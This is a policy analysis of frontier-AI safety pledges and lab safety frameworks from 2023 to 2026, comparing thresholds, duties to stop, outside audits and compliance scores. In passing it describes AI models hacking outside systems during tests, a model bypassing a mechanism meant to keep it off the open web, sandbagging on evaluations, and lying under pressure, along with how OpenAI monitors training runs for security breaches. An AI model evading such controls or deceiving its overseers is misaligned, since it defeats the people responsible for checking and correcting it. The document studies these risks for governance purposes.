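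The signatories declare that every company is "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and commit to four layers of controls. Most of the wording of these controls appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The original pledge had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in December. Stan (2026) sets them out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

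| Layer | What each company promises | Deadline | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | The roadmap, and any break-in that comes to light |
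| Internal team | To give a team the power to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 | Whether the company announces a team |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have an independent party assess whether the controls "are operating as intended" | Hire by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work | Whether the company names an auditor |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | Very little |

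If a company has not announced a roadmap by January, outsiders will be able to see that it missed a deadline. But nobody can show that a company failed to "aim" to hold a meeting, and a company that has hired an auditor could let the work continue for years without missing a deadline.

The clause about hacking looks easier to test, because a victim may notice a break-in. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached outside systems during tests. But the companies promised to implement "robust internal controls" to ensure that models don't hack, which is slightly different from promising that no model will. After a break-in, a company could answer that it had robust controls and that they failed on this occasion. A critic would need to know what the controls were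 to refute this.

The auditor and the board committee are the main checks on compliance. Their findings stay largely inside the company, because the auditor reports to the committee and none of the four points requires publication. OpenAI, for example, will not learn whether Google's controls work unless Google chooses to tell it, so the pledge gives rivals less reassurance than it could. The pledge also does not specify how independent the auditor must be. Eleven days earlier, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) had called for evaluators with full editorial control and no pay that depends on their findings.

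### Who follows up

The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted a charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That period ends around 12 February 2027, shortly after the last of the companies' deadlines. The task force has also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers.

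Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force and is also director of national intelligence, runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Emil Michael, a vice-chair of the task force, is building a system through which labs should warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The system would fill a gap in the accord, whose four points don't require companies to report incidents to the government.

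The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting, and it is unclear what they would do to a company that ignored the warning. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the December deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what consequences, if any, a company would face for missing one.

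### A start or a substitute

The best argument for the Joint Commitment is that so many rivals agreed to it. Meta and SpaceXAI, whose own 2025 frameworks recommended nothing to other developers, accepted the same terms as Anthropic. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that "this is a start", and the text supports this reading. Mascellino reports that the companies will meet regularly to develop standards and accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. They committed to the measures whether or not that happens, so no company can wait for legislation first.

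Trump argued that this approach balances progress with safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The December deadlines strengthen this case a little. Semafor's report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding" but says the meeting that set the deadlines "adds heft" to it.

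Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but did not sign the September 2026 agreement. No Chinese developer signed it either, although Zhipu AI had joined the Seoul pledge. However, the most capable US models come from companies that signed.

The main objection is the lack of enforcement. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no mechanism to uphold the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs can reduce the danger.

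The accord may also change little inside the companies. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that several of its practices were already in place at the signatories. Existing controls had not always worked. The model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed an OpenAI mechanism meant to keep it off the open web. The promise to hire independent auditors is probably the most useful of the four, because auditors might find such weaknesses before a model does, but its value will depend on the quality of their assessments.

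Duball describes the accord as a stopgap in the absence of federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. If politicians treat the accord as a reason not to legislate, it will become the obstacle that Ee and O'Brien feared in 2023. The codification clause makes that reasoning harder to defend, because the companies signed a text that anticipates a law.

### What the accord keeps and what it leaves out

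The Joint Commitment drops several terms of the earlier pledges and falls short of most of Anthropic's recommendations to the industry, but it is stronger in two ways.

| Subject | Pledges of 2023 and 2024 | Joint Commitment of 2026 | Anthropic's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Independent experts do part of the testing before release | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls | Third parties would ideally judge developers' arguments |
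| Security of model weights | Investment in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders | Not among the four layers | Roughly SL4 for novel weapons and automated research |
| Publication | Reports on capabilities and limitations; outlines of risk measurement | A roadmap for technical controls, added in December | Not among the central requirements, though Anthropic asks governments to mandate public risk reports |
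| Risk that remains too high | No development or deployment, under the Seoul pledge | The company must fix problems, but the text gives no rule for cases where it can't | A strong argument against catastrophe, with no stated consequence if a developer can't make one |
| Cyberattacks | A priority for testing | Named as a risk to monitor, with a clause on hacking by models | Not among the four dangers |

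The most important difference is what a company has to show. Anthropic recommends a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely, whereas an auditor under the Joint Commitment only has to check whether the company's controls work as intended. Such an audit would help with a failure like Anthropic's unfiltered contractor chats, where the intended filters were not running. But if a company deliberately put only light safeguards on a dangerous model, the auditor could truthfully report that they were working as intended, and the company would have kept its pledge without meeting Anthropic's standard.

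The accord also contains no capability thresholds, so a company's duties stay the same even when its models become able to replace its researchers. Anthropic recommends much stronger safeguards at that point. The accord doesn't commit the signatories to slow down either, although Amodei had called for a slowdown just over two weeks earlier. According to Duball, Amodei said after the meeting that ways of addressing AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion.

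The Joint Commitment covers cyberattacks and also requires more outside scrutiny than Anthropic's own policy does. Version 3.4 of that policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only in certain circumstances, while the Joint Commitment requires an outside auditor regardless of what the company's models can do. However, Anthropic could satisfy the commitment with an audit of its controls and still publish its next Risk Report without an outside review.

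### The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026

The newest and most general pledge is a set of ten principles for responsible AI development, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and other companies signed in early December. The principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles III convened at Dumfries House in Scotland about two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text. Microsoft, a large US developer, signed this pledge but not the September accord.

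According to LaCasse, the main aims are to protect the environment and ensure that AI serves people. Under the principles, developers should build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep humans in control of them. Other principles concern prudence, fairness and human dignity. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles are binding, and mentions no body to check compliance and no penalty for a breach.

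These principles are so broad that an outsider would struggle to prove a signatory had broken them. All current models sometimes give false answers, and a company whose model lied to users could say that it had designed the model to be honest and was still improving it. Transparency is a little easier to judge, since anyone can see whether a company publishes reports on its models, but a pledge to be transparent doesn't by itself specify how much of a report the company may redact.

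A pledge to keep humans in control is even harder to check. At the launch, Demis Hassabis, now Google DeepMind's chairman, said that companies should build AI as a tool and not as an "unaccountable, fully autonomous, or conscious entity". The labs already sell agents that work for hours without supervision but have not agreed on what counts as full autonomy. A company could hand more and more of its research to such agents while a person still formally approved each major decision. Outsiders would need to know how often that person overruled the agents, and how well the person understood the decisions, before accusing the company of breaking its pledge.

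## Measures common to the labs' own safety frameworks

Signatories to a joint pledge all commit to the same text. Labs can also converge, meaning their separate policies come to contain the same measure. Convergence needs no negotiation, and each lab can fit the measure to its own models. But each lab also decides what the measure means and can drop it without consulting the others.

METR compared three of these policies in August 2024 and twelve in its December 2025 edition. All twelve companies describe safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a way of updating the policy. Eleven address the security of model weights. Nine define capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Seven plan to bring out a model's full abilities during tests, for example by testing a version that almost never refuses.

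These counts overstate the agreement, because METR records whether a company addresses a subject, not how much it promises. OpenAI is among the nine companies with conditions for halting deployment, but its chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". Testing schedules also vary. Naver, a South Korean company, aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, Microsoft does so at least every six months, and Amazon retests before major updates.

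Some of the entries are also out of date. METR quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in which the company promised to pause training in some circumstances and, as a last resort, to delete model weights. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises only delays that depend on its competitors. Google DeepMind has also replaced its framework, and in July it listed version 3.1, from April 2026, as its newest.

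### One danger, several thresholds

Labs' safety frameworks can share a heading (the danger they plan for), a threshold (which models would trigger the plan), or an obligation (what the lab would then have to do). On automated AI research, five large labs share the heading but differ on the threshold and the obligation.

| Lab | Highest threshold for automated research | What the lab says it will then do |
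|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI that can replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress that probably stems from automation | Delay only if it has a clear lead or if all close competitors are careful |
| OpenAI | A "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
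| Google DeepMind | AI that can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Deploy externally, or internally where the risk is high, only after judging the remaining risk acceptable |
| Microsoft | AI that can automate all AI research and development "at a fraction of human labor costs" | Reduce the risk to medium, or pause development and deployment |
| Amazon | AI that can replace human researchers and fully automate the creation of dangerous frontier models | Withhold the model until it has adequate safeguards |

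OpenAI's example is a new generation of models arriving in 4 weeks, which implies that one would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. At double that pace, it would take 10 weeks. A lab that needed 7 weeks would be moving almost three times as fast as in 2024, which could meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's baseline is progress without significant help from AI, while OpenAI's is the pace in 2024.

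*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post from May 2026, argues that OpenAI's test for a fivefold speedup in progress would come too late. At that pace, a lab makes about three years of progress in seven months, and OpenAI requires the speedup to last "several months" without specifying how many. The post adds that self-improvement was the only tracked danger for which OpenAI reported no external evaluators in its GPT-5.5 system card. It proposes a halt once an independent body finds that models can complete tasks that take a person two months, with a 50% success rate. OpenAI could act earlier on its other test, the superhuman research agent, but it would have to decide for itself what counts as superhuman.

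OpenAI would probably cross its threshold later than Anthropic, but it would then have to do more. Anthropic declared in November that it had met its threshold, but this did not create an unconditional duty to stop. The two companies' policies therefore can't simply be ranked by strictness, even on this one danger.

### Baselines that can move

All seven large labs compared here have some test for biological and chemical weapons, but they measure a model's contribution against different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a hypothetical world without generative AI. Amazon asks whether a model adds anything to "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search", and Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack.

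The difference matters if a rival releases a dangerous model, such as one that can guide a novice through most of the work of making a known pathogen. The release would not affect OpenAI's comparison, because no such model existed in 2021. But Amazon could treat the rival's model as an existing tool and conclude that its own equally dangerous model adds little. Meta could reason that its model is no longer unique. As with marginal risk, if several labs used such baselines, each could cite the others' models as a reason to release its own.

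SpaceXAI instead tests how well a model refuses. It accepts a model for release if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The test doesn't measure what the model knows, so it is of little use for judging the danger if a thief takes the weights and removes the refusals. The threshold is also a fairly weak barrier to persistent users. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, a user who tried 20 phrasings of a question would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer.

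### Seven labs and nine measures

In the table below, a measure is "firm" if the lab states it and it depends only on what the lab's own model can do or how dangerous that model is. A measure is "conditional" if it also depends on rivals, on cost or feasibility, or on discretion the lab reserves with words such as "where appropriate". It is "absent" if the lab's framework does not promise it. The entries for Meta, SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Amazon describe the framework versions that METR compared in December 2025.

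| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | SpaceXAI | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical threshold | Firm | Firm | Firm | Conditional | Firm | Firm | Conditional |
| Cyber threshold | Absent | Firm | Firm | Conditional | Absent | Firm | Conditional |
| Automated research threshold | Firm | Firm | Firm | Absent | Absent | Firm | Firm |
| Misalignment | Firm | Conditional | Firm | Absent | Firm | Absent | Absent |
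| Weight security | Firm | Firm | Conditional | Conditional | Firm | Firm | Firm |
| Duty to stop | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Firm | Firm, deployment only | Firm | Firm, deployment only |
| Assessment or monitoring of internal use | Firm | Firm, partly in a 2026 post | Conditional | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Outside review | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Absent | Conditional | Absent |
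| Staff reporting channel | Firm | Firm | Absent | Absent | Conditional | Firm | Absent |

A specific requirement may still be lenient. On misalignment, SpaceXAI requires a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on a test of whether models lie under pressure, so a model that lied 49 per cent of the time would pass. Google DeepMind sets no maximum rate but promises periodic assessments once a model has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company can't rule out a loss of human control. OpenAI's framework treats related behaviour, such as deliberately doing badly on tests, as a subject for research. The company has since demanded "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" during training without saying how much is enough.

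#### Stopping

Microsoft makes one of the clearest promises to stop. If it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, "we will pause development and deployment" until it can. Meta writes "we will stop development" for a critical risk it can't mitigate, but the word "uniquely" in its definition makes that threshold harder to reach once rivals have similar models. Amazon promises not to deploy such a model but does not promise to stop developing it.

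OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says just as plainly, "We won’t deploy these very capable models until we’ve built safeguards". But the same update contained the exception for rivals' releases, which Fortune (2025) reported could apply even to a model with "critical risk". OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk. The table lists this exception only in the row on stopping, though OpenAI's right to adjust its requirements could weaken other safeguards too.

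Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is narrower. If a model becomes dangerous in the hands of terrorists or hackers, the company must find the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it, but this requirement does not cover "internal deployment or further development". The company may also consider whether other public models are as capable and less well protected. Securing the model's weights is a condition for further development, but Google DeepMind can meet it by matching the security of similar models elsewhere.

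The three labs with the strongest models have all made only conditional promises to stop, while companies with weaker models have made firmer ones. A firm promise may be easier to make when a company's models are far from the threshold. The four firmer texts were also written before Anthropic gave up its own promise, which may explain some of the difference.

A real case has already arisen under OpenAI's clause. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first model with critical cyber abilities. With the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI did not stop all work on it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, besides its two-week pause in training, the company had put its largest planned run on hold and kept many Astra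 workloads paused until they could move to more secure environments. The framework calls for a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so OpenAI controls when the halt ends.

#### Security and internal use

Google DeepMind now recommends security level "2+" instead of SL2 for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. The new level adds measures such as background checks, teams that look for insider threats, and attack exercises that simulate well-resourced groups. Its recommendations for automated research have not changed. Google DeepMind argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be skilled thieves, and that better automated defences against cyberattacks make more expensive security unnecessary. Anthropic's near-SL4 recommendation concerns better-funded attackers, so the two positions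 conflict less than they appear to from the numbers.

Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models against theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". That wording would not require Meta to adopt a measure that worked but cost too much. Microsoft makes a firm promise for high-risk models, but it aims to stop only "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" and does not mention attacks by states.

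Few labs have rules for models they use but have not released. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI did not monitor every training run that used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning runs (training by reward) and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work.

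This is more specific than anything in the other labs' frameworks, but OpenAI described it in a post as its "current implementation", which is easier to change than a formal policy. In the same post, OpenAI promised to revise the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers safeguards for research, internal use and release in turn.

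#### Review and reporting

The labs usually promise to consult outside experts if they think it useful. OpenAI will work with third parties "when available and feasible", and Meta involves external experts "where appropriate". G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, goes further and promises an annual external review of its framework. Anthropic makes a firm commitment to a yearly procedural check, but outside review of its Risk Reports is conditional. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a trial that OpenAI began in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

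Anthropic has the most detailed arrangements for staff who suspect a breach. They can raise concerns with any of several recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and can take a complaint about that officer to a board member. Microsoft also offers anonymity and protection from retaliation. SpaceXAI mentions only protections for staff who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide a reporting channel whether or not their frameworks mention it, so a company marked "absent" in this row may still have one.

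#### Chinese developers

The table includes no Chinese labs. 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments, but in December 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed all three as signatories that had not published a framework. This matters for Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, because a lab that publishes no framework gives its rivals less evidence that it is careful.

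### Why the frameworks overlap

Labs that worry about the same dangers may choose the same headings independently, so shared headings are weak evidence that one lab influenced another. Timing, citations and distinctive wording are better evidence.

The Seoul commitments are the best explanation for the number of frameworks. Three months after the summit, METR had three policies to compare. By the end of 2025 it had twelve, all from signatories. But Anthropic published its policy eight months before the summit, and Google DeepMind published its first version on 17 May 2024, a few days before it. The commitments also explain little of the frameworks' detailed content, because each signatory could write its own rules.

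There is good evidence that labs imitate one another. Google DeepMind cites documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR among those that informed its framework. Magic, a developer of coding models, describes its automated research threshold as a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling", a phrase that also appeared in Anthropic's version 2.2 without the word "compute". The labs' frameworks may also be similar because the labs used the same adviser. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Published company policies* offers labs two example frameworks, which METR calls illustrative, and invites them to discuss their plans. RAND's security levels are another common source. It is therefore easier to show that the companies drew on shared material than to determine who first persuaded whom.

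The Frontier Model Forum gives its members a way to exchange practices. Google DeepMind cites the Forum's technical reports, and Microsoft promises to share safety practices through it and use those that others contribute. This shows that the Forum influences its members, but not that any particular rule came from it. Its four founders (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) all have thresholds for automated research, but so does Amazon, which was not a founder. The founders also disagree on some questions where a shared standard would have been useful, such as whether to have a cyber threshold and when to stop.

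Legal deadlines can't explain the earliest frameworks, because SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both date from 2025, but they may explain later revisions. Under the EU code, a company must update its report on a model if it has reason to think that the justification for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". Google DeepMind uses almost the same test to decide when a new version of a model needs another full assessment. It also cites Anthropic's separate document on compliance with SB 53. The similar wording is strong evidence that the law influenced Google DeepMind's framework, but weaker evidence that it influenced the others.

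### What other labs promise

The closest equivalent to Anthropic's "strong argument" in other labs' frameworks is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk that is common in aviation and nuclear power. Google DeepMind promises to prepare one when a model reaches any of its critical capability levels. Before releasing such a model, the company must conclude that any increase in the likelihood of harm "has been reduced to an acceptable level". Google DeepMind promises to meet this standard, which is close to the one Anthropic only recommends to the industry.

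An internal body judges the safety case and may count rivals' poor safeguards in Google DeepMind's favor, which weakens the promise. The company also does not promise to publish the safety case.

OpenAI wants to apply the idea earlier, during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI in September, says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so OpenAI is recommending a standard that it does not yet promise to meet. Anthropic similarly calls its own recommendations a north star.

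| Anthropic's recommendation to the industry | Closest promise by another lab | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Strong argument on known weapons | Google DeepMind: a safety case before release | The company judges its own case |
| Strong argument on novel weapons, with security near SL4 | Microsoft: reduce the risk to medium or pause | No promise of SL4 |
| Strong argument that AI will not commit serious sabotage | Google DeepMind: periodic assessments, and extra safeguards if internal use is too risky | Internal use counts only if it is high-risk |
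| Automated research: protection against state-backed users and thieves | OpenAI: halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Much higher threshold for acceleration; exception for rivals' releases |
| Automated research: models without dangerous goals | Google DeepMind: a safety case before release or high-risk internal use | No explicit duty to consider whether AI has tampered with the evidence |
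| Automated research: controls on insiders, including the chief executive | None | No lab promises controls that reach the chief executive |

The labs' frameworks have the strongest counterparts to this recommendation for known weapons, where several labs also promise to hold back a model without adequate safeguards. Other developers could adopt the recommendation with few changes to what they already say they do. SL4 is different because Google DeepMind and Anthropic both recommend roughly that security level for fully automated research, but neither promises to adopt it alone.

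The labs differ most on insiders. Microsoft and Google DeepMind both include staff among the people who might steal a model, and Google DeepMind suggests that SL3 may include measures to stop any one person from accessing the weights alone. But it considers background checks, access restrictions and similar controls sufficient against misuse by its own employees at its present thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Anthropic's recommendation concerns a later stage, when AI can automate research. At OpenAI, the person who would need to be restrained under that recommendation also makes the final decision on whether to release a model.

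## How far labs keep their commitments

By the end of 2025, twelve companies had made commitments in published safety frameworks. It is harder to tell whether they keep these commitments, because much of what they promise happens out of public view. A company can also rewrite a promise before it has to act on it, which leaves anyone who relied on the promise no better off than if the company had broken it.

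In 2024, Anthropic broke a rule in its own policy by finishing evaluations three days late, and in February 2026 it withdrew its promise to pause. The delay did no harm and the withdrawal mattered far more, but a count of broken promises would include only the delay.

### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The researchers divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the original text. One indicator was whether a company limits access to model weights to staff whose jobs require it. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

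Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so the scores depend a good deal on judgement. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to vague wording in the commitments.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent.

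The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74 per cent, while the other ten averaged 41 per cent. This doesn't show that the Forum made its members more diligent, because all six also signed in the first round, and large AI developers have more staff to write public documents. Membership itself could also earn a point, because the researchers gave credit for belonging to a body that shares information about risks. But signing early doesn't explain the gap alone, since Inflection, the only first-round signatory outside the Forum, scored 37 per cent.

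The companies did worst on their promise to secure model weights. The researchers looked for evidence of cybersecurity around the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on staff access. The average score was 17 per cent, and eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points out of three.

The paper also gives an average of 23 per cent for weight security, and its tables show only ten zeros. Both differences come from Palantir, which has a zero in the text and full marks in the tables. The text also says that no company got full marks, so 17 per cent is probably the intended figure. Weight security has the lowest average of the eight promises on either figure.

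### What public evidence misses

A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence to give credit, not that they found a breach. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. Google, for example, got no credit for cybersecurity around its model weights, but it almost certainly has some. Companies have good reason not to publish how they detect insiders, since this could help thieves, and they may not be free to reveal what they have told a government. The 17 per cent is therefore better evidence of how little companies disclose about security than of how poor their security is. Some could probably disclose more, though, since each of the three points went to at least one company.

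Public evidence can also make companies look better than they are. The highest average score, 92 per cent, was for watermarking and other ways of marking AI-generated content. But half the companies had no models that produced audio or images, so they earned points without doing anything. The other eight averaged 84 per cent.

The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if a company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta's work with two child protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Because the researchers excluded press reports and leaks, a company that published a good policy and then ignored it could have scored well.

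The scores also don't show whether the pledge changed anything. Every company reported on what its models could do, but they might have done so anyway because customers want to know. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after signing a pledge, companies publish a report on what they did for each promise. Companies could also use the report to explain what they would have done without the pledge.

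The researchers blame much of the difficulty on the design of the commitments. The companies promised to work on "protecting children" and "advancing privacy", but the text did not specify how much work would be enough. Some companies promised to protect model weights even though they mostly don't develop models. The researchers recommend that future commitments define each goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and set different duties for companies with different roles.

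The pledge was also weak in scope. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4. Read literally, it required almost nothing of a company that stayed behind the leaders. The September text changed the threshold to the signatory's own best model.

Anthropic keeps a public page, last updated in July 2026, that explains how it is meeting its voluntary commitments. Wang and colleagues praise this practice as a partial remedy. It gives critics specific claims to check, but the company still assesses itself, and self-assessments can be generous. Salesforce, for example, credited itself with encouraging outsiders to report flaws because it had a bug bounty. The researchers withheld the point because Salesforce had not specified that the bounty covered its AI systems.

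### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than the White House commitments. The Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. For the summer edition, published in July, it gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six subjects. The evidence came from public documents and a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) answered.

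Seven experts then graded the companies on each subject, and the Institute averaged their grades. The panel included Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, Robert Trager of Oxford and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator and explained the grades in writing. The table gives the overall results and those for two of the six subjects. "Existential safety" covers a company's strategy for preventing AI from threatening humanity's survival, and its related research and controls.

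| Company | Overall grade | Average (out of 4.3) | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| SpaceXAI (listed as xAI) | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

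The panel judged each company's practices against an absolute standard, so these grades don't measure whether companies kept their promises. A company that promised little and kept those promises could still fail.

The Institute keeps the seven experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how closely they agreed. Small differences in score can also change a grade. SpaceXAI, for example, missed a D- by 0.05. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the winter edition to a C, but this may be partly because the Institute had added two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use.

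Two of the indicators also reward companies for cooperating or agreeing with the Institute. One is whether a company answered the Institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the Institute organised. A company could reject that statement and still keep all its commitments.

Some companies dispute parts of the evidence. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, for example, deny US allegations that they have military ties. The panel also criticised Anthropic over a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Iran. Dario Amodei has said he does not know how the military used the system, but that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision.

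### Late and missing reports

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute reports that one signatory, Z.ai, still had not published a framework more than a year later. It also tells another, Mistral, to publish a full one. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, published a draft in time for the summit and planned to update it within three months, but took about six.

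Reports on individual models have also been late or missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short report on the model's abilities and safety, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

OpenAI and Google had both promised the White House in 2023 that they would report on significant new models. Neither disowned the promise, but OpenAI said it did not apply to its model, and Google said it did not yet apply. OpenAI's argument was fairly plausible, because it had stronger models by then. Google's was weaker, because people outside the company were already using its model. The pledge did not appoint anyone to settle such disputes, so critics could call these cases breaches and the companies could deny it.

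### Rules rewritten before they apply

In the Index's most serious finding, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach certain red lines. Members of the panel called this a "moving goalpost". The finding is more robust than the grades, because anyone can compare a company's old policy with its new one. If the finding is right about Meta, the company has retreated from the plain promise in its 2025 framework to stop development.

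The Institute advises Anthropic to reverse its retreat on pausing, "restore credibility of commitments", and replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. It gives Google DeepMind similar advice about pausing, and advises OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the company's internal safety advisory group.

Anthropic has not followed the advice to restore its promise to pause, since version 3.4 of its policy is still in force. If it did, people would have reason to trust the new promise less than the original, because they have seen how easily the company could withdraw it. A new promise would be more credible if Anthropic also gave up some of its power to change it, for example by requiring the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent to any change.

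Anthropic has also rewritten smaller rules when they became inconvenient. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of ways in which it had fallen short of its first policy. Besides the late evaluations, it named three:

- The company had replaced a test of autonomy named in the policy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.
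- It had not designed the tests in one field to establish the required safety margin, which was meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic responded to the missing techniques by beginning to track such gaps systematically. In the other three cases, including the late evaluations, it changed or clarified the policy as part of its remedy. Each change was reasonable. For example, nobody could predict a model's abilities precisely enough to guarantee the sixfold margin. But a company that responds to most of its shortfalls by revising the rules will have fewer shortfalls next time, even if its conduct stays the same.

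A change in May 2025 mattered more in practice. That month, Anthropic put ASL-3 into force for the first time and also narrowed the range of insiders that the ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. It gave a reason for the change, but because of the timing, it never had to meet the stricter standard.

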